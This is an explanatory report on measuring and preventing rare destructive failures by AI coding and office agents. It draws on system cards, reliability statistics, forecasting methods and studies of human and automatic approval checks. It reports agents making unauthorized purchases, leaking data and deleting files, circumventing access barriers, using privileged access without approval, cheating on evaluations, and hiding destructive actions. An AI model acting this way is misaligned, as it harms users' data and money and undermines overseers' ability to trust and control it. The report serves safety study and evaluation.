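OpenAI reports that its next flagship model reversed the decline. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a new test in which agents work with email, web browsers, sales software and other office applications. OpenAI made the instructions ambiguous and gave different resources similar names, but left a safe way to complete each task. It ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, instructions that tell the agent when to stop and ask for the user's approval.

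| Unintended outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration (sending data where it should not go) | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Without the policy, Astra was far safer than Sol. But the policy alone cut Sol's unauthorized transactions by about four-fifths, almost as much as replacing Sol with Astra, and eliminated its destructive actions in this test. OpenAI gives users the policy by default, so the two columns with the policy are the fair comparison for them. In those columns, the rate of unauthorized transactions was 7.4% for Sol and 4.3% for Astra, and neither model took a destructive action.

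Sol's 0.0% is also a reason to be cautious about Astra's score, because Sol deleted users' home directories in July. That happened in a coding tool, and this test covers office applications, so a model can score zero on it and still cause serious accidents elsewhere.

Astra also responded better than Sol to obstacles, which preceded several of the accidents reported since 2025. OpenAI placed each model in a work task just after it had met a barrier, such as an error message denying access. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built this test after it finished training Astra, so Astra had not been trained on these tasks. Most of the situations were low-stakes, but an agent that tries to get around about one barrier in five still needs limits on what it can access.

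When OpenAI repeated its simulation of internal coding work, Astra received about 53% fewer flags at level 3 or above than Sol, though it still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval. This is real progress, but Sol had done worse than GPT-5.5. If Sol's rate was double GPT-5.5's, for example, Astra would only have returned to roughly GPT-5.5's rate.

The next model may have been another setback. Reuters reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI dropped its planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

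### Anthropic's results

Anthropic reports a larger improvement on a test of destructive actions on production systems. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the three. Anthropic later reported that reckless and destructive actions were also substantially less common in Opus 4.8 than in Opus 4.7.

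Opus 4.6 deleted the PocketOS database, although it was about three times safer than the previous model on this test. As with OpenAI's test, the 8.2% is not a failure rate for ordinary work.

A lower failure rate also does not guarantee fewer accidents. If the rate in ordinary use fell thirtyfold while agents took fifty times as many actions, accidents would rise by about two-thirds. Each action would be safer for the user, but a hosting company could receive more calls from customers who had lost data.

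### General capability or specific training

Operators can expect each new model to be safer if these improvements come from general capability making agents more careful, but improvements that come from specific training could disappear whenever a developer changes its priorities.

The best evidence that specific training reduces destructive mistakes comes from comparing versions of the same model. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* notes that Anthropic's auditors found several cases in which earlier versions of Mythos took destructive actions without disclosing them, and none in the final version. The earlier versions were presumably about as capable, so the difference probably came from later training. The final version still took reckless shortcuts when little was at stake.

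The results are less consistent for model size. Larger GPT-5.6 models were better at preserving the user's edits, but in the office test without the confirmation policy, Sol made unauthorized transactions in 38.0% of cases, compared with 24.6% for the smaller Terra. A larger model may understand more, which would help it recognize a conflicting edit, but it may also be more persistent and complete a purchase it should have left to the user.

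Rabanser and colleagues suggest that developers have deliberately trained for safety and accurate confidence, since both improved while consistency barely improved. They say they can't confirm this because the companies keep their training methods private.

Capable models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, which could make them look safer than they are. OpenAI found that Sol reasoned about how it would be graded more often than GPT-5.5 did, though very rarely in the simulations based on real work. OpenAI points out that a model can also look less safe than it is, when it acts carelessly because it wrongly believes it is in a toy environment. In real work, an agent that made the same mistake might delete a live system.

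Capability therefore seems to make careful behavior possible without ensuring it. An operator considering a new model should look for results on destructive actions specifically, rather than assume that a higher score on coding or reasoning tests means fewer accidents.

### Longer tasks and Ord's model

Even if an agent makes fewer mistakes per hour, it may fail just as often if its users give it longer tasks. Ord's constant-hazard model, in which every minute of human work carries the same risk of failure, makes this precise. If h is the length of task that the agent completes half the time, its chance of completing a task of length t is:

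P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

The agent's chance of success is 50% when t equals h and 25% when t is twice h. The longest task it can complete with probability q has length t = h × log₂(1/q), which is 0.32h at 80% and 0.0145h at 99%. An agent can therefore reach 99% success only on tasks up to about one-seventieth as long as those it completes half the time.

The chance of success depends only on the task's length, t, divided by the model's horizon, h. If failures were already rare, a new model with ten times the horizon will fail about a tenth as often on the same tasks. But if users respond by giving it tasks ten times longer, each task will be as likely to fail as before, though users will get ten times as much work done per failure.

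METR's original estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, provide a simple check on Ord's constant-hazard model. METR put the 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes. From that, Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes. Opus 4.5 was thus much less dependable on short tasks than a constant hazard would imply.

A likely reason is the mix of easy and hard tasks that Zhao described, which lowers the 80% horizon without showing how the risk changes during any one task.

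The estimates are almost useless at the reliability an operator of a production system would want. For Opus 4.5, Ord's formula gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes. METR instead fits an S-shaped curve that relates success to the logarithm of task length, and extending it from the 50% and 80% estimates gives about seven seconds. Both figures are extrapolations, and they depend heavily on the assumed curve.

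For newer models, even the 50% horizon can be uncertain. When METR (2026) discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to cheat on its tasks, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks. The resulting estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider this a robust measurement. Under Ord's model, the interval would put Sol's 99% horizon anywhere between 11 minutes and about a week.

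Failing a task is also different from doing damage. METR's horizons measure whether an agent completes the task, so an agent that gives up harmlessly counts as a failure. But Joey Kudish's agent finished his task correctly and then began deleting files from his home directory, so it would have passed a test that checked only the finished work. A longer horizon is evidence that an agent can do more, but researchers have to count destructive actions to learn whether it takes fewer of them.

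### Whether errors become more erratic

Long tasks may also change the kind of mistakes agents make. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They divide a model's error into bias, the error it repeats on every attempt, and variance, the error that changes between attempts. They call the share of error that comes from variance "incoherence".

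Suppose an agent attempts the same cleanup task 100 times and deletes the wrong folder in ten of those attempts. An engineer can probably reproduce and fix the fault if the agent deletes the same wrong folder for the same reason each time, but if the folder varies, there may be no single fault to find.

The researchers found that errors became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. Larger models tended to be more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but in several settings they were more incoherent. They conclude that greater scale alone is unlikely to remove erratic behavior, and they expect some future AI failures to resemble industrial accidents.

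A more incoherent model can still be safer, because incoherence is the share of a model's errors that are erratic. For example, an old model might make 100 errors in 10,000 tasks, 20 of them erratic, while a new model makes 25 errors in the same number of tasks, 15 of them erratic. Incoherence has risen from 20% to 60%, but there are fewer erratic errors. The study measured wrong answers and failed tasks, so it can't establish whether destructive actions follow the same pattern.

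Erratic errors are less likely than systematic ones to make a whole fleet of agents fail at once, but they are harder to find in testing and to remove through training.

### Redwood's attempt to train for high stakes

Well before companies deployed coding agents, researchers tried to train a system to almost never fail. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, gave a language model the deliberately simple task of continuing short stories without describing an injury to anyone. They trained a second model, a classifier, to reject any continuation that described one.

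The project tested an idea similar to Christiano's suggestion of training on simulated catastrophes. Human contractors tried to write passages describing injuries that the classifier would miss, some using a software tool that helped them alter the text. The researchers then added these examples to the training data and repeated the process.

On ordinary stories, even a classifier without this adversarial training reduced the rate of injurious continuations from about 2.4% to 0.003%, close to the lowest rate the researchers could measure. Adversarial training made the remaining failures harder to find. The average time a contractor needed to find one rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

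This was an improvement, but it fell well short of the goal. A classifier that failed about three times in 100,000 on ordinary text still had failures that a person could find in less than an hour. The result shows that a model can fail very rarely on typical cases and still fail on many unusual ones. It does not prove that the method would fail now, because the models of 2022 were much weaker than today's. Users of coding agents don't search for unusual cases, but across millions of tasks some will meet them by chance, as happened in September 2026 to the developer whose test copy contained 614 junctions.

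## Whether a rare failure can be measured before deployment

An operator who sees no failures in a test learns only how high the failure rate could still be. A few thousand trials can rule out an agent that makes a destructive mistake once in a few hundred actions, but they provide almost no evidence about a mistake that happens once in a million. Statisticians and software engineers worked out most of these limits long before language models existed. Researchers have since found ways to estimate lower rates than counting failures allows, but so far mostly for harmful text.

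### The rule of three

Suppose an agent completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would have produced a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the one for which:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

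p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. With no failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | What they could be | Highest rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | One model's runs in the Princeton τ-bench study | 2.3% |
| 250 | Prescriptions checked early in the Utah pilot | 1.2% |
| 10,000 | One day's actions by a firm's 50 agents | 1 in 3,300 |
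| 3 million | Ten months of the firm's actions | 1 in 1 million |
| 1.1 billion | 300 years of the firm's actions | 1 in 360 million |

The last row is the rate that the firm would need for a 1% chance of failure in a year.

The trials also have to be independent. The τ-bench runs consisted of five attempts at each of 26 tasks. If an agent's success depends entirely on the task, the repeated attempts add no information, and 26 tasks without a failure rule out only failure rates above 11%. The real bound is between 2.3% and 11%. Running 130 different tasks is therefore better for finding rare failures than running 26 tasks five times, although measuring consistency requires repeated runs.

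One failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a developer who expects one failure would have to plan for 4.7 million trials instead of 3 million to support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million. Requiring 3 million trials without a failure would also reject many agents that are good enough. An agent that fails once in 2 million actions has half the target failure rate, but it would have only a 22% chance of passing. To pass 95% of the time, an agent would need a failure rate of about 1 in 58 million.

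Whether testing is affordable depends mostly on how many dangerous actions the agent will take. If each simulated trial cost 50 cents, 3 million would cost $1.5 million, and the 1.1 billion in the table would cost about $550 million. But a small business whose agent takes 1,000 irreversible actions a year could accept a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 and have only a 1% chance of an accident each year. It would need 300,000 trials without a failure, which would cost $150,000. A model developer could reasonably pay for that on behalf of many small customers, if they all used the agent in much the same way.

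### The 1993 case against testing

Two papers from 1993 applied this reasoning to software that controls aircraft and other machines whose failure can kill. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, one copy of the system would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before it failed. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see a failure, and one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

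Testers can also fix each bug as they find it and use the trend to predict how reliable the program will become. Butler and Finelli took data from an earlier experiment in which a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough for flight after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

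*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why fixing bugs improves reliability more and more slowly. Bugs that cause frequent failures appear early, so the remaining ones rarely cause failures and take longer to find. Removing one of them also improves reliability less. In data the paper cites on some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running time.

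A fix can also introduce a new fault, so testers need another long run without failures before they can trust the repaired program. This is a greater problem for AI agents, because retraining a model to correct one mistake may change its behavior in unrelated situations. Tests of the old version may then provide little evidence about the new one.

Combining several separately written programs would shorten the tests only if the programs failed independently, and Butler and Finelli point out that engineers can't confirm this. Suppose each of three programs fails once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, two should fail together about three times in 100 million hours. If the true rate were one in 100,000 hours, more than 300 times higher, a full year of testing would still have a 92% chance of finding no joint failures. An operator who multiplies an agent's failure rate by a check's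 miss rate also assumes independence and has the same difficulty verifying it.

Slow systems are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that handles one input a day would need about 1.3 years of testing, instead of a million, if testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. An agent can be closer to this case than a flight controller is, because it might take only one irreversible action an hour and its developer can run thousands of simulated copies at once.

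The difficulty is then to make the simulation realistic and judge the results correctly. In a short retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their basic message but accepted that faster, cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. They added that doubts about the test equipment, and about the method for deciding whether each result is correct, matter more in longer tests. An AI judge that misses one harmful action in ten could report a clean test of 3 million trials even if the agent had failed several times.

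They also objected to readers who took them to mean that nobody could measure software reliability beyond a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Engineers who can measure it but don't may miss opportunities to reduce the risk.

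### What a clean record predicts

Calculating the chance that an agent will get through the next month without an accident requires a prior, meaning how plausible each failure rate seemed before the test. Bayesian statistics combines the prior with the test results. The rule of three doesn't use a prior, so it can't give this chance.

Littlewood and Strigini assumed that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate, λ, and used a flat prior, which treats all values of λ from zero upwards as equally plausible. The chance of t₀ hours without a failure is e^(−λt₀), so after a clean test of that length, high values of λ become much less plausible than low ones. Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over the remaining uncertainty about λ gives:

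P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀/(t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a system that has run for a long time without failing has even odds of lasting as long again. A firm whose agent has gone one month without a failure would have a 50% chance of a second clean month, but about an 8% chance of 12 more in a row. It would need 19 clean months for a 95% chance of one more.

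Under the flat prior, the rule of three can also be read more simply as a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/n. Without a prior, the rule means only that a higher rate would have made zero failures in n tests unlikely.

But the prior is pessimistic, and Littlewood and Strigini called it rather unrealistic. It gives a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 failures an hour the same weight as one between zero and one. An operator who knows that thousands of similar firms have used the same agent safely for a year has good reason to expect better than even odds.

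They therefore tried a more favorable prior. They asked what an observer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, that a system had even odds of lasting a million hours. In one example, the observer had to start out 46% confident that it would last that long. The test raised this to only 50%, so nearly all of the confidence came from the prior.

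A developer's record with earlier products could provide a strong prior. If nothing is known in advance about how often a development method succeeds, and it has worked n times out of n, the chance that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successful models, the sixth would have an 86% chance of meeting the same standard. Littlewood and Strigini considered even this kind of estimate optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones.

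### The aviation standard

Littlewood and Strigini explain why aviation's target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is reasonable. If a critical system just met this target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure of that system. An aircraft has many such systems, so the fleet's total risk would be higher.

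By the rule of three, demonstrating that a system meets the target would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure. Aviation authorities did not demand this evidence for software. Littlewood and Strigini, who took the target from Federal Aviation Administration guidance, note that it excluded software faults. The guidance that airliner manufacturers followed for software described good development practices and documentation. It set no numerical limit on errors because its writers had found no estimation method they could trust.

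Aircraft certification is a good precedent for requiring strict engineering and a separate approval process for agents. It is a weaker precedent for requiring a specific failure rate, because it doesn't show that testing before deployment can prove complex software fails less than once in a billion hours.

Other industries have faced the same problem. The international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing of software at SIL 4, its strictest safety level, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. It also acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

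Under British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s, Littlewood and Strigini report, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needed a lower rate, its designers had to add separate safety mechanisms. About 30,000 trials without a failure can support a claim of one in 10,000, and that many trials is feasible for many systems. An AI operator could adopt a similar rule and not rely on any failure rate lower than its tests can support, even if the developer believes the model is safer.

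### Driverless cars and deaths

Driverless cars are a useful comparison because at least one company has published a very long driving record. In 2016, RAND's *Driving to Safety* estimated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. This estimate also follows the rule of three, since 3 deaths divided by 275 million miles is about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate at the time.

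Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost RAND's distance, but people have died in crashes involving the cars. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three fatal crashes, in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas, and reports that the Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. Only the first two count in a comparison with RAND's distance, because the Dallas crash happened in August and the company's mileage figures do not cover that city.

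At the national rate of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect about three deaths over Waymo's distance, with a 43% chance of two or fewer. Waymo's two fatal crashes are therefore compatible with a fatality risk no lower than an average driver's. The 95% upper bound on its rate is about 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, roughly twice the human figure. The comparison is approximate because the national rate counts deaths rather than crashes and includes freeways, where driving conditions are different.

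Counting only the crashes that Waymo caused would lower the total to zero and the upper bound to 1.1 per 100 million miles. But a fair human benchmark would then have to exclude crashes that the human driver did not cause, and would also be lower. Either way, the mileage is not enough to establish that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are more common. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The difference is 55 crashes, which implies about 3 for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. Waymo chose the benchmark and did the analysis, but other evidence also suggests that its cars crash less often. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026) describes a July study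 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower than human drivers'.

A large fall in serious injuries probably means fewer deaths as well, since the same kinds of crashes tend to cause both. But this inference depends on deaths making up about the same share of serious crashes for Waymo as for human drivers. A rare software fault that stopped a car from braking at high speed could kill someone without first causing a series of minor accidents. The record also covers a limited range of conditions, since the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

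Operators of AI agents can count near misses, such as attempted deletions that a permission rule blocked. Near misses are far more common than disasters, so a change in their rate shows up sooner. But counting them will not reveal a kind of failure that has no milder version.

Waymo also collected most of this evidence by carrying passengers for nearly six years. Its record supports expanding the service, but regulators did not have that record when they first decided whether to allow the cars.

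### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A test that records only success or failure does not show how likely failure was. A model that answers two queries safely may have had a 1 in 100 chance of a harmful answer to one and a 1 in 100 million chance for the other. Jones and colleagues measure this chance, which they call the elicitation probability, for each test query. They then use the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest ones in a much larger deployment.

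Researchers can calculate the probability of one fixed reply without waiting for the model to produce it. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and multiplying the probabilities of the pieces in the reply gives the probability of the whole reply. A chance of 1 in 100 million is therefore as easy to measure as a chance of 1 in 10.

The forecast relies on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

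ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A riskier query has a higher score. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. For a wide class of distributions, the logarithm of this share falls along a nearly straight line at the high end:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here a is negative. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that only one query in n exceeds is the point on the line where S equals 1/n:

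Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

Converting this score back into a probability gives e^(−e^(−Q(n))), the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has a chance of at least 1 in 100 million of producing a harmful reply, and one in 1,000 has a chance of at least 1 in a million. As powers of ten, these are 10^−8 and 10^−6. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter while the number of queries has grown tenfold. If the line stays straight, the exponent will shrink by another quarter with each further tenfold increase:

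| Number of queries | Forecast for the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | 1 in 340 |

A developer who sampled one reply to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly have seen no harmful replies. According to the forecast, a deployment of a million queries will probably include a query that produces a harmful reply once in every few hundred attempts.

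Jones and colleagues tested the method on several of Anthropic's Claude models, mostly with requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals or biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

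Forecasts of the chance that at least one query would produce the harmful reply were off by a factor of about 20 on average. Even a tenfold error could lead an operator to expect one accident a decade when the true rate is one a year. The method is better suited to warning a developer that a rare problem will appear at scale than to certifying that a failure rate meets a precise target.

The researchers also tried the forecasting method on choices closer to an agent's decisions. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of its highest chance of choosing the bad option were off by five percentage points on average. But a model may behave differently when it has real tools than when it answers multiple-choice questions.

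These forecasts covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, because the researchers had to check them against real results. Extending the line to billions of queries assumes it stays straight well beyond that range. Since the line depends on only ten queries, a different test sample can also give a noticeably different forecast.

### Sampling from an altered model

Angell and colleagues measure the risk of a query differently. They alter the model so that it misbehaves more often, collect its replies, and correct for the alteration using importance sampling, a standard statistical method for studying rare events.

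To alter the model, the researchers compare its internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and calculate the average difference. Adding this difference to the model's activity while it writes makes harmful replies more likely. They can also blend the altered model with the original, or let the altered model write only the start of a reply. Either adjustment keeps the replies close to ones the original could have written.

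Let p(x) be the probability that the original model writes reply x, and q(x) the probability that the altered model does. Let h(x) be 1 if a judge considers the reply harmful and 0 if not. After sampling k replies from the altered model, the researchers estimate the original's rate of harm as:

estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Each harmful reply from the altered model counts for less than one because the altered model produces it more often than the original does. Suppose the original gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model gives one in five. If the alteration increases the probability of every harmful reply by the same factor, each has a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. A sample of 500 replies from the altered model would contain about 100 harmful ones. Their weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original model's rate. A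 sample of 500 replies from the original would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful replies.

Direct sampling would need more than a million replies to match the precision of this ideal example. In practice, Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and estimated rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. This gain is much smaller than in the ideal example because the weights vary. If the altered model rarely produces one kind of harmful reply that the original sometimes gives, a few heavily weighted replies can dominate the estimate, or the sample can miss that kind altogether.

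Checking estimates this low is also difficult. The researchers compared them with 10,000 replies from the original model. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, a sample of that size would include one harmful reply on average, and more than a third of such samples would include none. The comparison is good evidence that the estimates are accurate for rates around 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, but much weaker evidence for the paper's lowest estimates, one of which is about 5 in a trillion.

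A single reply to each request can be a misleading test of a model's safety. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to each of five models. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B chose its most likely reply, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached 64%, so two models that look equally safe in an ordinary test can differ in how often they fail at scale.

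All five were small open models, which anyone can download, and none reasoned at length before answering. The method requires access to the model's internal activity, so a company that rents a commercial model can't use it without the developer's help. The method also depends on an AI judge, which can miss a harmful reply or flag a harmless one.

### Long tasks and unfamiliar situations

Both methods deal with single replies, while agents destroy data at the end of long sequences of actions. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend theirs by multiplying together the ratios of p to q from every turn, but they haven't tested this. If the ratio at each of 200 steps were randomly 1.2 times too high or too low, the weight of a typical run would be off by a factor of about 13. Some runs would then count more than a hundred times as much as others, so a developer would need a very large sample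 to get a stable estimate.

A shorter test could start just before the dangerous action. A developer could collect situations in which an agent was about to delete something or send money, and estimate the chance of the wrong command in each. A command is short, so its probability is easier to calculate than that of a whole session. But many current models reason before they act, and the chance of the command depends on that reasoning, so the developer would have to sample many chains of thought. Neither study tried this on an agent with working tools.

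Such a test would also need to include situations like those the agent will meet in use. Jones and colleagues assume that queries in use come from the same distribution as queries in the test, and Angell and colleagues drew both sets from the same collection of rewritten requests. Neither method can estimate the risk of a situation unlike any in the test. For example, a set of ordinary cleanup tasks might not have included a test copy full of links to live files, like the one in the September 2026 accident.

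A test can also stop being representative when conditions change. The Tyler center treated 500 patients safely with the Therac-25, which ruled out only accident rates above about 0.6% per patient. Even that limit applied only while the center's operators still typed slowly.

Developers can reduce this problem by drawing test cases from recent real use and repeating measurements after launch. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability as queries arrive and using its growth to forecast how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk. An operator could then withdraw an agent's permission to delete files before the first accident, but only if someone had already thought to measure that kind of deletion.

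## Whether a human or an automatic check stops the bad action

Testing before deployment misses some failures, so many operators add a last check at the moment the agent acts. The simplest is a permission prompt. The program that runs the agent shows the user each risky action and carries it out only if the user approves. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code originally asked before every file change and every command.

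A user who read each approval prompt carefully could stop many destructive actions. But it is hard to keep reading carefully when nearly every request is harmless, and AI companies are now giving the job of checking requests to a second model.

### Why approval becomes a habit

At the firm whose 50 agents take 10,000 actions a day, a reviewer who spent five seconds on each action would need almost 14 hours to check one day's work. Suppose the firm required approval only for the 80 irreversible actions a day, and 1 in 10,000 of those was harmful. The reviewer would see a harmful request about once every four months, after roughly 10,000 harmless ones. Until then, a reviewer who approved everything without reading would get the same results as a careful one, so nothing would prompt the careless reviewer to change.

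Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for a rare event, tends to decline over time. Automation bias is the related tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners decide on agents' requests, cites evidence that people pay less attention to a security warning after seeing it repeatedly. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites a 2010 study by Böhme and Köpsell in which people tended to accept consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate.

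The prompts often give users little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. A user can read that line and still not know which files the command will change.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. These high rates are weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of requests if only 1 in 10,000 was harmful. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, perhaps because they read plans more closely than prompts, or perhaps because they preferred another design.

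Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* identifies problems with user review as a factor in 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports involved both.

People seem to do better when bad requests are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who ruled on every action blocked these seven about 60% of the time, but 12 of the 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

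Another group in Yan's study first set standing rules to allow, forbid or ask about each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but asking often failed to stop unrequested actions because they approved two-thirds of those the assistant asked about. Overall, this group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than those who decided on every action.

### Anthropic's test of human reviewers

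Anthropic's August post gives the most direct comparison of human and automatic review. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran.

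The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic check's rate stayed flat.

This decline fits the research on habit, but other causes may have contributed. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. The testers who clicked fastest may have been the most likely to reach 50 prompts.

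Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the results to justify making auto mode the default for most individual and team plans. It did not list the commands or define "clearly dangerous" precisely, so outsiders can't judge how closely the commands resembled those in real accidents. Many agents that destroyed data used an ordinary cleanup command on the wrong target, which may be harder for humans and models to recognize. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk.

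Still, these weaknesses can't easily explain such a wide gap. Even if developers protecting their own work were four times as good as the testers, they would catch about 54% of the commands, well below the check's 89%.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and the flagged sessions may not represent the rest.

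Human review can still work when each decision needs some thought. In Utah's prescription pilot, the first physician to review each case disagreed with 9% of the renewals the AI recommended, although these physicians knew they were evaluating a new system. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes production changes by hand, but its results suggest that this works only if users review a few important actions carefully.

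*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of reviewer fatigue to argue that asking reviewers more often can make an agent less safe. As an illustration based on Anthropic's figures, suppose a screening tool placed 90% of harmful actions among the riskiest 1% of requests. A reviewer who saw only those requests and caught 17% of the harmful ones would stop about 15% of all harmful actions. A tired reviewer who saw every request and caught 5% of the harmful ones would stop only a third as many.

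### What the automatic check sees and decides

In auto mode, a separate model reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, including its proposed next action. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but wrong justification can't sway the check. Actions that only read information usually proceed without review.

The check decides whether each remaining action is dangerous and whether the user authorized it. The default rules cover irreversible deletions, changes to shared systems and similar risks. Anything the agent decides to do on its own counts as unauthorized unless the user has approved it. If the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

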